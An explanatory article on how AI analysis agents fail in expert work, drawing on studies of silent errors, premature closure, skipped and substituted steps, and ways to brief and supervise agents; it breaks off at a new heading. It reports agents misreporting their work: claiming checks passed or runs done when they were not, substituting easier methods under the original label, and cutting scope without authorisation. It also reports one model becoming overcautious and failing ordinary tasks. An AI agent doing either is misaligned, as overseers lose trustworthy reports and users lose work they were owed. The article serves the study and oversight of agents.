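# How AI agents fail in expert analysis: unjustified conclusions, skipped steps and human correction

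## What an analysis agent does and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, search and files. Agents now carry out whole analyses like those done by statisticians, clinicians and engineers. They read sources, clean data, run calculations, weigh explanations and write up a finding. Sometimes an agent settles on a conclusion before the evidence supports it, or skips a step that the method requires. Readers often can't detect either mistake from the finished report, which makes the work hard to supervise.

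Agents are still very capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for the evaluation nonprofit METR in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Their judgment is weaker. METR's staff also scored evaluations that models had designed, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful.

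### From question to report

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It keeps no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains, and it can only write out a request to use a tool. The scaffold does the rest: it is the software around the model that prompts it, runs its tool calls and feeds the results back. (Usage varies. Hugging Face keeps "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the software that runs the loop, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms.)

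Suppose a hospital's readmission rate, the share of patients who return within 30 days of going home, rose from 12 to 15 percent in a year, and the medical director asks an agent why. The scaffold passes her question to the model with a list of tools, such as a database connection and a program that runs code. The model writes a request to list the database's tables. The scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes a query that counts readmissions by month, and the scaffold runs it and returns the counts. This loop continues, perhaps for a hundred rounds, until the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call.

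The trace records the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and any visible reasoning from an agent's run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome. For example, an agent's statement that it has booked a flight is part of the trace, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An analysis rarely has an equivalent database entry to check. If the readmissions report contains the phrase "adjusted for patient risk", a reader has to check the trace to find out whether the agent made the adjustment.

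An analysis has five stages, though an agent may return to earlier ones. First, the agent has to define the question, including whether to count a patient who returns to a different hospital and which months to compare. Second, it gathers evidence from tables, coding manuals and perhaps the minutes of a ward meeting. Third, it carries out the analysis by cleaning records, removing the cases that the definition excludes and calculating rates. Fourth, it draws a conclusion from the results. It has to weigh possible explanations against each other, such as patients going home too early, the hospital admitting sicker people, or a clerk starting to record planned visits differently. Fifth, it writes the report.

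*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) names four small commitments an agent makes when it turns a plain question into code: the data source, the scope, the meaning of each field and the statistical definition. A mistake in any of them carries into later steps. If the agent takes the billing date for the discharge date, for example, every 30-day window after that is wrong, but the next calculation still runs.

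### Leaps, skipped steps, substitutions and silent errors

An **unjustified leap** is a claim or decision that the evidence gathered so far does not support. In the hospital case, the agent plots the average length of stay, finds that it fell in the same months that readmissions rose, and writes that early discharge caused the rise. This may well be true, but the agent has not checked whether the patients who went home early are the ones who came back.

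A **skipped step** is one that the task or method requires but the agent does not perform. For example, the hospital's definition of a readmission excludes planned returns, such as those for chemotherapy, but the agent never removes them.

In a **substituted step**, the agent does something easier than what the task requires, usually without saying so. For example, the director asked for a comparison that accounts for how ill the patients were, which requires working through diagnoses and laboratory results. The agent instead adjusts for age, which already has its own column in the data, and describes the result as "adjusted for patient risk".

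A **silent error** is a wrong result with no error message or other visible sign. Suppose the agent joins the admissions table to the discharge table by patient number, but one ward writes its numbers with a leading zero. The join drops that ward, yet the code runs and the chart looks normal. Because the term describes whether a mistake is visible, it overlaps with the others. For example, if the agent skips the step of removing planned returns, the inflated rate that results is a silent error.

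Silent errors are common in data work. Yan and colleagues studied DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent with a built-in routine for checking its own work. They examined 580 of its runs that scored zero on three sets of test problems. In 405 of them (70 percent), the agent gave a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure. In one example, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but its code paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows.

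The pattern holds well outside office data. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built computer simulations of factories, and every failed attempt that had not run into a limit was a silent error, 30 in all. In half of these, the agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but did not stop the operator, so the simulation counted the break as work and showed the operator as busy 94 percent of the time instead of 88. An automatic check that the simulation builds and runs blocked none of the 216 attempts that had to pass it. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on official European statistics and found that, under the best of four set-ups, 18 of the 87 answers that ran were silently wrong.

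Plain lack of knowledge is a different fault. An agent without the rule on planned returns cannot apply it, and the cure is to supply the rule. An agent that writes the rule into its plan and then counts every return has the knowledge and skips the step. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some idea of the proportions in medicine. Its breakdown of agents' failures in simulated examinations has 348 cases of poor hypotheses and 291 of settling on a diagnosis too early, against 90 of inadequate investigations and 9 of wrong disease codes. The paper concludes that missing knowledge was the smaller problem. (A language model did the sorting, so the proportions are rough.)

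Coding slips should also be treated as a separate kind of error. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, has a category for errors in which the agent has the right intent but writes the wrong code. The lost ward fits this category because the agent meant to join the tables correctly.

A tool crash is the easiest failure to recognise because it leaves an error message in the trace. If a database query times out, the agent can try again, and a supervisor who searches the trace for errors will find it. Crashes become dangerous when the agent substitutes something else for the step that failed. For example, the full query might time out, and the agent might run it on the first 10,000 rows instead and carry on.

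### Premature closure

Doctors make an error that looks much like a leap. It is called premature closure, and it means failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 cases of diagnostic error and found that premature closure was the most common cause and that faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

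For *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students twelve written cases, screen by screen, and timed their reading. A misleading detail at the start of a case cut the mean accuracy score from 0.27 to 0.11, and the students read faster, at 0.44 seconds a word instead of 0.49. The same detail at the end cut accuracy to 0.17 but did not significantly change reading speed. Students who saw the detail early seem to have made up their minds and then skimmed. The instructions told them to work fast and that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

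Language models can behave in a similar way. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that kept to a diagnosis of infection through all three rounds of a case and never identified the main diagnosis, a relapsed bone-marrow disease. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested this tendency in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both since superseded), by removing the correct option from medical exam questions and telling the models they could decline to answer. On questions in the style of the US licensing exam, the models still picked a wrong option 55 to 81 percent of the time.

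The comparison with medicine covers only behaviour. Handler and colleagues use a wider definition than the medical one, counting any inappropriate commitment under uncertainty. A model answering one exam question can meet that definition without having made an earlier diagnosis or neglected later findings. The causes may differ as well. Al Essa and colleagues trace closure to people's confidence in an early hypothesis and to gaps in the knowledge needed to distinguish similar diseases. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a model may express low confidence and answer anyway because its decision policy favours responding. Reading time also has no obvious equivalent in an agent. The closest measure in a trace is probably the number of queries made after the first hypothesis appears whose results could have overturned it.

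### No test to pass

Someone who supervises a coding agent can run tests to check its work. Anthropic notes that software lends itself to pass-or-fail checks, while the quality of research depends on the task, and experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive. The readmissions question can be answered with several defensible methods. One analyst would match patients across the two years by illness, another would fit a regression to all of them, and the two could attribute different shares of the rise to early discharge without either being wrong. A gap between the agent's figure and the expert's own is therefore weak evidence of a mistake. There is also no known answer to check either figure against, since the director asked because she didn't know why readmissions had risen.

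An agent can also skip a step and still get the right result by luck. Suppose planned returns add two points to the readmission rate in both years. The agent will then find a three-point rise whether or not it excludes planned returns. But if the cancer unit doubles in size the next year and the hospital runs the same code again, the rate will jump only because there are more planned returns.

In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tried to count such cases by having a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write database queries for 100 questions under three styles of prompt. The model answered 20, 22 and 24 questions correctly, but 11, 13 and 11 of those correct answers rested on queries that failed the paper's checks for faults such as a missing filter or a total in place of an average. These are small numbers from a weak model, and because the checks compare each query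 with a reference query, a sound query written another way could count as a failure. The share would surely be different for a stronger agent, but an expert who compares only the answer with a known value will still pass every one of these cases.

### Two taxonomies of agent failure

Unjustified conclusions and skipped steps are a small part of what can go wrong in an agent. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collects 397 failure records from the research literature and 1,196 episodes from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. It sorts failures into 65 types and records the stage of the work, the capability involved (such as reasoning or carrying out actions), and whether the fault lies with the agent, something outside it, or both. For example, a tool call can fail because the agent made up an input or because the service was down.

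The two sources contain very different mixes of failures. External tool failures make up 26 percent of the GitHub episodes and 3 percent of the literature records, while planning failures make up 0.7 percent of the episodes and 8 percent of the records. Li and colleagues warn against reading either set as a rate of failure in real use, because public bug reports expose execution problems more readily than an agent's internal decisions. The warning is very important for silent errors, since people seldom file a bug report about a result that looks right.

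*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures by whether they appear in an agent's reasoning, its control flow (whether it continues, repeats itself or stops) or its actions. The paper defines ten categories and gives each a test that a language model can apply to the trace of a run. But on 303 runs with deliberately planted failures, the paper's diagnostic program named the right category at most 46 percent of the time.

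The closest matches between these schemes and the terms above are as follows.

| Failure | Li and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified leap | Goal misunderstanding; reasoning failures in planning or in the final synthesis | Context Miss, which includes firm conclusions without supporting evidence; Wrong Context, which includes going ahead on an ambiguous request |
| Skipped step | Planning Failure; Plan–Execution Mismatch | Premature Termination; Instruction Unfollowing; Action Mismatch (missing action) |
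| Substituted step | Plan–Execution Mismatch | Action Mismatch (action substitution) |
| Tool crash | External API/Tool Failure | Execution Failure |

The ten tests fit skipped steps least well. Bi and colleagues detect Premature Termination by checking whether the final output meets the stated end conditions, and Instruction Unfollowing by comparing the final output with the instructions. A readmissions report with every requested section could pass both tests even though the agent never removed the planned returns. Action Mismatch would catch the omission only if the agent had announced the step immediately beforehand. If the method requires a step that nobody wrote down, none of the tests covers it, so someone who knows how to do the analysis has to notice that it is missing.

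## Setting the question and gathering the evidence

An agent can go wrong before it calculates anything. The medical director's question about readmissions doesn't specify, for example, which months to compare or whether she wants every cause or only the main one. She may not have noticed these gaps.

### Settling on one reading

Asking her would take a minute, but agents often don't ask, or ask once and give up. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, using one language model to play the client and another, the agent, to do the job. Simulated clients are usually very helpful, so they had a third model rewrite the client's character over 15 rounds. They kept versions that made the agent fail more often and rejected those in which the client too often invented facts or made the task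 impossible. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, scores fell in all twelve kinds of task, by 5.8 to 33.7 percentage points. Six other models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, also did worse in each of the four kinds of task they attempted.

One client behaviour that went with failure was staying silent about a wrong inference or a half-finished piece of work. The agent then carried on with its first plausible interpretation. Xie and colleagues describe the link as an association, since each behaviour went with several kinds of failure. They chose the runs for this part of the study because the agent had succeeded with an ordinary client and failed with a difficult one, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is.

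In one run, the client wanted a Python function that describes the wind from a temperature and a wind speed. The agent asked about three things in a single message: the units, the cut-offs for words such as "cold" and "breezy", and the style of the phrase. The client didn't know the units, said a simple phrase would do, and ignored the question about cut-offs. The agent assumed Fahrenheit and miles per hour, made up its own cut-offs and delivered the function. For a temperature of 10 and a wind speed of 3, the client's rules gave "cold and gentle", but the function returned "freezing with a light breeze". The client had instructions to answer any repeated question, so the agent only needed to ask again.

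The size of these effects depends heavily on which model plays the client. When Xie and colleagues had two other models play the same difficult client, the drop on telecom support tasks shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5. But the failures seem real. Human reviewers read 150 of them and found that in 143 the client had behaved fairly and the agent had made an identifiable error. An expert who hands over a question and then goes into a meeting is much like the silent client.

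*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice when they should hold back. It covered 17 models, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were current in spring 2026 and have since been replaced. Each test pairs a complete task with a version that has a single alteration, such as a missing detail, that should make the agent ask or decline. An agent passes only if it does the first task and holds back on the second. On ambiguous instructions, the best model passed 53 percent of pairs.

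One instruction asked for World Bank data but left out the year. Gemini 3 Flash picked 2020 without mentioning that it had made a choice. A reader who sees "2020" in the result will probably assume somebody asked for it. In five other cases, the instruction contained an ambiguous word or a contradiction that the agent should have asked about. For example, "reconcile" could mean reporting differences in stock or buying more. None of the models raised the problem with the user.

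### Guessing instead of looking

Once an agent has a question, it has to find out what the data look like. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 traces by hand from three models released that year: IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. All three ran without the extended reasoning that newer agents do before they act, so their failure rates are surely higher than those of current models. The traces are still useful because they show plainly how a guess gets into an analysis.

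Roig gave Granite a sales database and a tool that displays the database's structure. Without using the tool, Granite queried a table called "orders", which did not exist. After the error message, it listed the tables and found "enterprise_orders", then guessed the column names and got another error. In 13 of 30 attempts, it then inspected the structure and wrote a correct query. In some of the others, it kept guessing column names, or it dropped the condition that limited the question to one region and added up the orders from all of them.

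A query with a wrong table name produces an error message, but one with a wrong filter value usually doesn't. Granite sometimes filtered on a region code such as "SW" without checking which codes the column contained. No rows matched, so the query returned zero, and Granite reported that as its answer. The hospital agent could make the same mistake by searching for patients discharged to "home" in a table that records them as "HOM". It would then report that no patients who went home came back to the hospital.

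DeepSeek V3.1 was more careful. On a simple version of the database task, it looked up the region codes in 27 of 30 runs and got all 30 right. On a version with six questions, it checked some columns and forgot others, and its score fell to 14 of 30. Some questions concerned a company that was not in the database, so the right answer was zero. DeepSeek sometimes found that the company was missing, chose one with a similar name and reported that company's figures instead. It often acknowledged the swap in its reasoning, but the error is very hard to catch from the result alone because the figures are real.

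Reading only a small sample of the data also caused errors. In a task with four spreadsheet files, DeepSeek failed 10 of 30 runs, and in every failure it had read only a few lines of each file before writing its code. In some of these runs, it assumed "East" included Northeast and Southeast, although the files treated the three as separate regions.

Newer models also skip look-ups. In one case Liu and colleagues describe, a traveller gave a booking reference, but the tool for verifying travellers needed the reservation's internal number. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 entered the booking reference, got the message "Traveler not found" and stopped. Ten other models passed, including Claude Opus 4.7, which looked up the internal number first. But five of eleven models, including Opus 4.7, failed a similar task because they skipped the tool that would have generated the identifier they needed. In another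 case, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for an event in only one of three systems, didn't find it and gave up. If an analysis agent writes "there is no record of a change in discharge policy" after a search like that, it has drawn an unjustified conclusion.

Some of Liu and colleagues' tasks hide the problem in a tool's output, so an agent can find it only by looking there. The GPT-5 models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 failed to reach that output in at most 3.1 percent of runs, while the other models missed it in 8 to 20 percent. But across all 17 models, 74 percent of the failures came after the problem had appeared in a tool result and the agent went ahead anyway. Making an agent look things up is therefore necessary, but it won't be enough.

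### What a summary leaves out

Agents often work from summaries because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose the minutes of a ward meeting record that the average stay fell by a day in March and, in the next sentence, that the ward had just moved its long-stay patients to another building. A summary that keeps only the first sentence is accurate, but it makes early discharge look like a much better explanation for the drop than it is.

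*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of loss changes a decision. The study used 300 management discussions from the quarterly filings of large US companies and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. GPT-5.4-mini cut each document to 20 bullet points, about 4 percent of its length. Two other small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full text or the bullets. Each estimated the chances that the company's shares would return less than −5 percent, between −5 and +5 percent, or more than +5 percent over the next quarter. The most likely range determined whether the model's call was bear, neutral or bull, which correspond roughly to sell, hold and buy.

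The call changed for 31.5 percent of the filings and 24.9 percent of the earnings calls. Some of that is noise, since rereading the same full text also changed a model's call for 7.0 percent of filings and 5.7 percent of earnings calls, averaged over the two models. Subtracting this noise leaves about 24 and 19 percentage points that come from the summary.

| What the model read | Filings: changed calls | Earnings calls: changed calls |
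|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain 20-point summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep comparisons and caveats | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an agent that checked them against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Klement (2026), in *Flippin' heck*, a commentary on the study for investors, gives higher rerun rates of about 11 and 9 percent. Those are for Gemini alone. Gemini changed its call on 33.0 percent of the summarised filings and 23.9 percent of the summarised earnings calls, so the same subtraction leaves about 22 and 15 points. Either way, the summary did much more damage than the randomness of the model. (The subtraction is only approximate, because a random change can cancel one that the summary caused.)

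The bullets could do this even when they were true. Lee and colleagues split each filing into single facts and labelled each one as a headline, context or boilerplate. Context includes comparisons, caveats and anything else that helps the reader interpret a headline. It made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but 9 percent of those in the summaries. When they added the missing context back to summaries that had changed a call, the original call returned in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts restored it in only 16 to 19 percent. The gap was narrower for earnings calls.

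On an earnings call, for example, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome, a planned US missile defence system, as an opportunity it could not yet quantify. It also warned that older programmes might bring further losses. One summary listed Golden Dome as a main source of new upside and left out the warning. Gemini's verdict was neutral when it was given the full transcript and bullish when it was given that summary. The verdict stayed neutral with a second model's summary, which kept both the warning and the point that Golden Dome could not yet be quantified.

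Better instructions helped with filings but made no clear difference for earnings calls, where plain summaries had already kept more of the context. Even when summaries had 40 bullets instead of 20, judgments still changed much more often than they did on rereading. Checking two summaries against the source gave the lowest rates in the table, though the improvement over better instructions alone was not statistically significant. The checking agent searched the source for the points on which the summaries disagreed and read only the passages around them, which a human supervisor could also do.

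Small, cheap models made all the decisions in this study, and human analysts might notice a missing caveat. A changed decision is also not always a worse one. But when Lee and colleagues also tried plain summaries in a commercial forecasting product, it forecast share returns less accurately than it did with the full documents.

### Writing the briefing

An expert can prevent many of these mistakes by setting the question, method, limits and required checks in a briefing before the run. The best evidence is two small changes to the instructions that Roig reports. Granite's score rose from 13 of 30 to 30 of 30 when its task included an instruction to inspect the database's structure first. For the six-question task, DeepSeek got a similar instruction, plus a rule to answer zero if a company was missing. Its average over eight rounds of tests rose from 53 to 87.5 percent.

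A briefing for an analysis should specify the exact quantity wanted, the data the agent may use, the method, the checks it must run, and when it has to stop and ask. The quantity should be defined precisely enough that two analysts working separately would count the same patients. For the readmissions question, a short briefing might read as follows.

> Calculate the percentage of patients discharged alive from this hospital who had an unplanned admission here within 30 days, and compare discharges in 2024 with those in 2025. Count admissions up to 30 January 2026, so that patients discharged in late December have their full 30 days. Exclude planned returns as the coding manual defines them. Then estimate how much of the rise is due to earlier discharge, sicker patients and changes in recording. Use the admissions, discharge, diagnosis and laboratory tables, the coding manual and the ward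 minutes. Do not take dates from the billing table. When you rely on the minutes, quote the passage with the sentences around it. Before the first calculation, list the tables and columns you will use and every distinct value in the columns you will filter on. Adjust for illness with diagnoses and laboratory results, not age alone. Give the number of patients on each ward before and after every join and exclusion, and investigate any result that is zero or empty. For each explanation of the rise, run at least one query that could show it to be wrong. Stop and ask if a table or code named here is missing, if two sources disagree on a definition, or if you cannot carry out the method as written. Ask one question at a time, and repeat it if the answer does not settle it. Make minor choices yourself and list them at the top of the report.

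The ward counts would expose the join that dropped a ward because of its leading zeros. Listing the values in each column would have stopped Granite from filtering on "SW". The rule about asking one question at a time comes from the wind function case, in which the agent asked three questions in one message and got no answer to the one that mattered.

The instruction to stop and ask needs the most care. Liu and colleagues added a strict version to every task, telling the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. The share of task pairs that Gemini 3 Flash passed rose from 40 to 63 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's share rose from 37 to 58 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, got worse. It held back more often when it should, but its success rate on ordinary, complete tasks fell from 76 to 56 percent. A milder sentence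 that allowed the agent to ask had similar but smaller effects on all three. This is why the sample lists specific events that should stop the run and leaves minor choices to the agent. An expert who switches models should probably retest the wording on a task that needs no questions.

### Guidance before the agent commits

A briefing covers only what the expert thought of in advance. The rule that Roig gave DeepSeek covered missing companies but not missing status codes, and most of the remaining failures involved status codes. The medical director can't warn an agent about a ward's leading zeros if she has never seen the table. This is a reason to give some guidance later, after the agent has explored the data but before it builds anything on what it found.

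In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that fix software bugs. In 500 recorded runs, the agent typically made its first change to the source code 60 percent of the way through. Before that, it mostly read files, reproduced the bug and ran tests. PAUSE blocks that first change. A separate model, the planner, then reads the task and the record of the run so far and writes one plan covering the likely cause, the code that needs to change and the reason for the repair. The agent continues with the plan in its conversation, and PAUSE does not interrupt it again.

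Patel and colleagues measured a 16.8 percent gain in solved problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports, with Qwen3-coder as the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner. The gain was 14.7 percent on a version that covers nine programming languages, with a different scaffold. The timing of the plan mattered because an earlier plan had too little of the investigation to draw on, and a later one had to undo changes that the agent had already built on. PAUSE also did better than a method that waits for signs of trouble such as repetition, by 3.2 percent on the first set and 3.7 percent on the second. Such a method can miss an agent that is working in an orderly way towards a bad repair.

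The principle probably carries over to analysis, but the numbers don't. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than Qwen3-coder, so some of the gain may come from the planner's ability rather than the timing. Patel and colleagues also had tests that showed whether each bug was fixed, but no such test exists for the readmissions question. They didn't try a human expert as the planner, and even a good plan can lead to wrong code.

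In an analysis, the closest equivalent to the first edit to source code is probably the first query that produces the rate the director asked for. It is a less clear marker, because an agent may run dozens of small calculations while it explores. If the agent stops just before this query, the expert can read the list of tables, codes and exclusions and correct the plan using what the agent has found. It is also harder for the expert to favour a method because of its result when they haven't seen the result yet.

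## Carrying out the analysis without omitting steps

An agent with a clear question, good data and a sound method still has to carry out every step, and a correct result doesn't prove that it did. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a case from a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary lab tasks. The lab had filmed fruit flies while an LED switched on and off, and tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average those figures across all the flies.

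The agent instead used one fly, which had an unusually large amount of labelled data, to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's averages, so the results fell within the lab's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers noticed the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. The project's lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

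Suppose, for example, that the light changes three flies' speeds by 1, 4 and 10 millimetres per second. The average change is 5, and the lab accepts any answer within 1 of it. An agent that uses only the second fly gets 4 and passes. If it uses only the third fly, it makes the same mistake but gets 10 and fails.

The shortcut also hides how much the flies differ. With changes of 1, 4 and 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about −6 to 16, so three flies aren't enough to show that the light has any effect. If the agent copies the second fly's figure to the other two, all three changes become 4 and the interval has zero width. The effect then looks certain, and a check of the average alone wouldn't catch the error.

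Agents can also get full marks on simpler jobs without following the procedure. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, earned a perfect score on customer-service tasks. In 48 of them, it broke at least one procedural rule. For example, the rules required a calculator tool for arithmetic, but 11 times the agent did the sum itself. In one case, it correctly wrote $248 + $259 = $507.

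### Doing less than the task requires

Longer projects give an agent more chances to leave something out. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave agents 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions each had to meet. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions. They had to run the experiments and submit a new paper with its code and logs. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched each agent up to five times to let it review and finish its work.

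To count as valid, a submission had to report honestly what the agent had done, include everything the task required, and reach the scientist's targets. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents did all three. This makes the agents look worse than they are, because missing a single condition failed a submission. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 84 percent of the conditions specific to each problem. But 120 of the submissions violated a method or protocol requirement, even though the agents had been given those requirements.

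GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, which is a concern. Its verdicts matched the scientists' on all 41 judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal, but GPT-6 Astra had produced none of the papers in that comparison.

Lee, Kim and colleagues then studied the traces of 64 submissions. An AI agent labelled the traces first, and three researchers checked each label. They looked for three behaviours: accepting weak checks as proof that the work was complete (lenient self-verification), cutting down the task without permission, and carrying on after a shortfall instead of going back to fix it (too little backtracking). Many runs showed more than one of these behaviours.

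| Agent | Runs studied | Lenient self-verification | Too little backtracking | Unauthorised reduction of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| All | 64 | 58 | 34 | 21 |

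Weak checking was nearly universal, and only GPT-5.6 Sol often avoided it. The last three models in the table reduced the scope of the task in 12 of 17 runs, compared with 9 of 47 for the others. The samples are small, and the agents didn't all work on the same papers. The table also has no runs from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that met the most conditions, so the rates for the best current agents are probably lower.

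Claude Fable 5 checked its own work too leniently in one set of experiments. It planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two settings each, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included only one setting for those families. It then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the launcher. The checker therefore reported "41/41" complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent kept relying on the checker in its later reviews.

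Claude Opus 4.8 reduced the scope of a quantum simulation task that required it to test its method on eight combinations of four problems and two chip layouts. It skipped two computationally demanding runs, argued that their results must equal those of an existing run, and copied the existing figures into its table. Its final check covered only one of the layouts, but it reported a pass for both. The agent had confirmed its argument on the two less demanding problems and noted the change in its log, so the numbers may well be right. But the task required a record of each run, and nobody had authorised the agent to skip any.

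In another task, the same model ran one baseline method once instead of ten times, then stated that every method had ten runs. The baseline involves no randomness, so ten runs would have been identical. An expert would probably have approved this shortcut if the agent had asked.

GPT-5.6 Sol backtracked too little when it developed a new way to predict the energies and forces of atoms in metals. Its method beat the standard one when fitted to 80 percent of the data, but did worse on the full dataset and on all three of the other materials the agent had to try. After a lot of work on the method, the agent wrote up these failures as limitations, checked that its records were complete and stopped, although it had no deadline and had not reached the goal.

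Extra time doesn't seem to correct these habits. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median run lasted 19.5 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's lasted 2.9 hours, yet GPT-5.6 Sol met far more of the conditions. Lee, Kim and colleagues also found no clear difference in quality between longer and shorter runs by the same agent.

### Good plans and wrong code

A common safeguard is to have an expert approve the agent's written plan, but this works only if the code follows the plan. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested this by having an agent redo a published analysis of 7,802 eyes with a disease that damages central vision and is treated with repeated injections into the eye. The original data and code are public, so the researchers could compare the agent's work with the original line by line.

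The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, 27 times. In nine runs the model only had to suggest research questions, in nine it had to write a statistical plan and carry it out, and in nine it had to carry out a plan that the researchers had written. Three runs in each group used a chat window, three used a coding tool and three used a more independent desktop assistant.

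The agent proposed 18 questions, which reviewers rated an average of 4.2 out of 5 for clinical importance and 3.0 for novelty. A third of the questions were about whether patients had completed their initial course of injections. Three of the 18 needed information that the dataset didn't contain.

The methods in all nine plans were suitable. The main one was the Cox model, which estimates how a factor such as a patient's initial vision changes the rate at which patients reach an outcome. One outcome was good vision, defined as reading at least 70 letters on an eye chart.

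Seven of the nine runs that wrote their own plan left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes that belonged in the first analysis, because their code used "more than" a cut-off instead of "at least". All six runs in the chat window and the coding tool made the same mistake. An expert who repeated the analysis there to check it would have got 5,794 every time and might have taken that as confirmation. Yet when the researchers asked the model about the published study in a separate session, it gave the correct figure of 5,978.

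The two best plans led to the worst code. One plan treated vision as a continuous score, but the code split it into categories and crashed. The other excluded the number of injections from the Cox model, but the code included it, which changed the hazard ratio from 1.434 to 1.329. A ratio of 1.434 means that for every five extra letters patients could read at the start, their eyes reached good vision at a 43 percent higher rate. The least detailed plan led to the right number of eyes and a ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to show that detail does harm, but an expert who approves a plan still can't assume the code is fine.

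With the researchers' own plan, the agent got the number of eyes right in seven of the eight runs that finished. The plan also told the agent to leave the injection count out of the model and explained why, but the agent included it in all eight runs. In four of them, the hazard ratio was 12 to 15 percent too low. In the other four, it was within half a percent of the correct value, so an expert who checked only the ratio would have approved a model with the wrong formula. The paper suggests that language models copy a visible pattern more reliably than they follow an instruction to omit something.

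One run used Python instead of R, the language of the original code, and cut the patients' follow-up into too many intervals. Its table had 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The error raised the model's concordance, a measure of how well it ranks patients, from 0.749 to 0.867, which would have looked like an improvement without the reference analysis.

The agent also left out a test that a statistician would expect. A Cox model assumes that the relative effect of each factor stays constant over time, and the agent did not test this in any of the original runs. When the researchers later asked explicitly for diagnostic tests, the agent did them in 17 of 18 runs. Several variables violated the assumption, including in the original published model, so a result that matches the published one can share its faults.

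The figures in the agent's reports nearly always matched its logs, although in one summary the agent described a corrected rerun without mentioning that the first attempt had crashed. Clinicians rated 8 of 17 narrative summaries fully satisfactory. Seven had a minor problem, and two had serious ones. In one of those two, the agent declared a drug superior on an outcome for which the original study had found no difference. The other came from the run with too many intervals, which had reversed the effect of initial vision on how long good vision lasted. The agent called the reversal a paradox and offered a clinical explanation for it.

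All of this comes from one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned. An agent working directly on hospital records would also have to clean them, so it would have more chances to make mistakes.

### Clean runs and wrong science

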